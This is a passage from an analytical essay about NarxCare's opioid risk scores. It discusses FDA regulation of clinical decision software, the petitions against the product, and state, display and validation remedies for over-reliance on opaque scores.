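A Narx Score comes close to this standard because the prescriptions appear on the same page as the score and the weights are in the manual. Its clearest failing is that a score of 000 may reflect only missing data.

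The ORS has no guideline for a physician to read, and the company withholds the coefficients. This may not matter legally, because the FDA now asks for a summary of the method at a level of detail suited to the user. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this as a way for companies to protect proprietary technology. A physician may therefore be able to "review the basis" of a score, in the FDA's sense, without being able to recalculate it or judge whether it is right.

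The validation evidence is a bigger problem for Bamboo Health. The FDA wants test results described so that clinicians can judge how the software would perform on their own patients, and the company's precision figure of 75 percent would mislead them. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the ORS may not allow independent review, mainly because so much of it is proprietary.

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Van den Hoven made much the same point about epistemic niches. How this applies to NarxCare is unclear, because physicians use it both in planned visits and in emergency departments at night.

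### Two petitions and no ruling

On May 1, 2023, Lynn Webster, a pain specialist, and Michael Barnes, of the nonprofit Center for U.S. Policy, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, send Bamboo Health a warning letter and begin a mandatory recall. Webster told Anson, in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, that the tipping point was reviewing the records of a doctor whom the authorities had accused of improper prescribing solely because of a risk score.

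On July 21, 2023, the FDA declined to act on the petition because requests for enforcement are outside the scope of the petition process, so it did not rule on Bamboo Health's claim to be exempt.

The Doctor Patient Forum, a nonprofit for people with pain, filed another petition on March 11, 2025. It asked the FDA to classify and regulate NarxCare as a medical device, write clear guidance for risk-scoring software and make companies disclose their algorithms for independent review. Because the petition asks the FDA to classify a product, it may be harder to dismiss as a request for enforcement. It had drawn more than 1,000 comments by May 2025. The FDA's list showed no reply in late April 2026, and none seems to have been reported since. Medscape found that the FDA's device center had denied most of the petitions it decided after July 2024. The new guidance also weakened the petitioners'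 position, because they can no longer cite the sentence about risk scores.

Classifying NarxCare as a device might bring the FDA into conflict with state law. Ben Zegarelli, a lawyer who specializes in device regulation, told Axios that the agency could instead treat the software as a state matter because it serves state-run databases.

The FDA also hears little about harm from exempt software. According to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026), the agency's 2024 report on such software found more benefits than risks but acknowledged that harms may be underrepresented because nobody has to report them. If the man with the Narx Score of 571 broke his hip after a refusal, the FDA would probably never know. In July 2026 the agency opened a comment period of about a month for an updated report. The American Hospital Association has long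 urged the FDA to avoid policies that discourage hospitals from adopting decision support, but it accepts that the FDA should regulate software that replaces a clinician's judgement.

Device regulation would probably not cover software that monitors physicians. KFF Health News describes one company, Qlarant, that works with agencies including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Its algorithms look for questionable prescribing and flag doctors for investigators, but they don't diagnose or treat anyone. Qlarant says the algorithms have had no independent peer review and that some errors are inevitable. Even if the FDA regulates the ORS well, a physician who fears being flagged by such a system still has a reason to refuse to prescribe opioids.

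### What states can change

State programs don't have to wait for the FDA, because they choose what to buy. Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska, Utah and Wisconsin use other companies' services for their databases, according to the Medscape article, and Kentucky and New York collect their own data.

States can also ask for changes. Bamboo Health told Axios in 2023 that four states had requested additional information in NarxCare, such as a patient's overdose history. This could help physicians, because a past overdose is a better warning sign than the use of a third pharmacy, but it would also show another sensitive fact about patients to the clinics they visit.

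A state that keeps the scores could make testing a condition of the contract. Iowa, for example, has some leverage because it has been looking for a new way to fund NarxCare. It could ask Bamboo Health to score past patients, then have independent researchers compare the scores with the state's death records. The state would learn how often Iowans with a given score had died, even if the company kept its coefficients secret.

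### Making the score easier to judge

Bamboo Health's newer display lists the main factors behind a patient's ORS, which makes the score a little less opaque. The display would work better if it gave more context, such as noting that a patient's six prescribers share one address, and if it showed "not calculated" instead of an ambiguous 000. No published trial appears to have tested whether listing the factors improves decisions.

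A display could also state the score's positive predictive value. At the death rate assumed earlier, one patient in a thousand each year, it might read: "Of 1,000 patients flagged at this level, about 3 will die of an overdose within a year." This would correct the most dangerous misunderstanding of the ORS without requiring the physician to know statistics. The evidence for this is indirect. Mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist once they knew how often an AI system was wrong, but nobody seems to have tested how physicians respond to such a statement about opioids. The figure would need to come from recent patients in the same state, and the company has not published one.

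Physicians may ignore a warning that is wrong 997 times in 1,000. If refusing the drug is the only response they consider, they would usually be right to ignore it. But they might then also forget to offer naloxone, which is worth doing even when the risk is low. The display could list options beside the score, such as naloxone, an earlier follow-up visit or a call to the other prescriber. The FDA accepts lists of next steps under criterion 3, so the software could keep its exemption if it also meets the other criteria.

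### Changing when the score appears

Physicians might anchor less on a score if they recorded a provisional plan before seeing it. The emergency physicians whom Baehren and Weiner studied changed their stated plans in both directions, which suggests that people can commit to a view and still revise it, but Goh's trial with GPT-4 raised the possibility that physicians cling to first impressions. These studies did not compare showing scores before physicians made a plan with showing them afterward, so the case for this remedy rests mostly on plausibility.

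It would also take time. According to figures from the American Medical Association (AMA) in the Medscape article, clinicians and other users made 1.4 billion database queries in 2023. An extra minute for each would add about 23 million hours a year. Software makes many of those queries automatically, so the actual added time would be lower, but still considerable for a busy clinic.

A hospital could ask physicians for a plan whenever they start or stop an opioid, whatever the patient's score. Asking only when the score is high would mean fewer requests, but physicians would soon learn that a request meant a high score, and this would anchor them before they saw the score.

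A physician can do some of this without new software, by reading the prescription table before the scores, asking the patient about anything odd and writing down a reason other than the score. These steps would take a few minutes and wouldn't relieve time pressure, so they would be harder for the emergency physician at three in the morning.

### Showing the record alone

A state could stop displaying the scores but keep showing the prescription records. Physicians would then no longer depend on the ORS, only on a record they can check. They would lose the Narx Scores' quick comparison with other patients, and a pharmacist who now sees only a number would have to open the full report.

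Without the score, some patients in danger might go unnoticed. In Bamboo Health's test of version 1 in another state, about 9 percent of the people who died had scored 500 or more, compared with 2.5 percent of the survivors. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 patients die of an overdose in a year. A cut-off of 500 would flag 9 of them, along with about 2,500 people who survive. At that cut-off, withdrawing the score could therefore lead to at most nine more deaths, and only if every flag would have led to something that saved the patient. The true number would probably be smaller, because many of the nine would have records that look alarming without a score.

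Preventing nine deaths is still worthwhile, but the other 2,500 patients matter too, particularly if some of their physicians respond by cutting off long-term treatment. No trial of NarxCare has measured either effect, so a state takes a risk whether it keeps the scores or withdraws them.

### Patients and outside researchers

Beverly Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum objects that patients have no way to "see, challenge, or correct errors in their score". Patients can already ask a state to correct a false prescription entry. Seeing the score would let them notice that something was wrong before a physician refused them, which addresses van den Hoven's error condition.

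Correcting entries would not help the man whose six prescribers all work at one clinic, because his record is accurate. He would need to attach an explanation for the next physician to read. Some patients might invent explanations, so the clinic or pharmacy would have to confirm each one, which would take staff time.

The FDA's rules may discourage companies from giving patients access. Software that makes recommendations to patients rather than professionals falls outside the exemption and is a device. A patient version of NarxCare could therefore subject Bamboo Health to the regulation it says it is exempt from. Physicians could probably avoid this problem by letting patients look at the physician's screen.

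Independent validation would make physicians' dependence more reasonable but would not remove it. A physician still could not check a particular patient's ORS, but would have good reason to believe that somebody has the evidence, which is what Hardwig requires. The AMA told Medscape that it has encouraged Bamboo Health to submit its algorithms to peer review. The company told KFF Health News that it continues to validate the ORS against current overdose trends, but did not answer questions about the score's accuracy.

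### Factors a physician can change

Age and gender make up about a fifth of the weight in version 2 of the ORS, and physicians can't change either. A model built on the dose, overlapping sedatives or the absence of naloxone would at least identify something the physician could change. But a factor can predict harm without causing it, so a physician could then lower the score, for example by cutting a long-term patient's dose, and leave the patient no safer or even less safe. Such a model would need evidence that changing each factor helps, which a regression on past deaths cannot provide.

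States could also run simpler models themselves. In *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model*, Tseregounis, Shin and colleagues (2026) took a logistic regression that members of the team had built from California's prescription records and tested it in Kentucky. "Modifiable" seems to mean that agencies can adapt the model, not that physicians can change its inputs. The model predicts whether a patient who starts an opioid will become a long-term user, meaning more than 90 days and at least three prescriptions. It uses the first 30 days of prescriptions, so it cannot inform a physician's decision to write the first one.

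The California model ranked 314,105 Kentucky patients from 2023 very well, with a c-statistic of 0.919. The best of five models that the researchers built specially for Kentucky reached 0.930. Its flags were much less reliable. For every 1,000 patients, the published sensitivity and specificity imply roughly this:

| | Became long-term users | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 123 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 848 |

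About 16 percent of flagged patients would become long-term users. The paper reports 18 percent, which fits the slightly higher rate of long-term use across 2021 to 2023. The model is better at ruling out long-term use. Only about 0.6 percent of unflagged patients became long-term users, compared with 2.9 percent of all patients. Tseregounis and colleagues suggest that this could make physicians more confident about treating acute pain in low-risk patients, a use that few people have considered for the ORS.

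The original California model took a team more than a year to build, and the Kentucky models took a data scientist a month. Adapting the California model took a week. Because the code is public, a state's analysts could inspect every coefficient, test the model on the state's own patients and change it. Physicians would still rely on those analysts, but the analysts could answer their questions.

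The model cannot replace the ORS, however, because it predicts long-term opioid use rather than overdose. Long-term use may be the right treatment for the woman whose doctor has treated her pain for eight years. If physicians treated the prediction as a warning of harm, they might stop opioids early for patients who need them. The researchers advise against relying on such models alone, and they have not yet tested whether using theirs helps patients.
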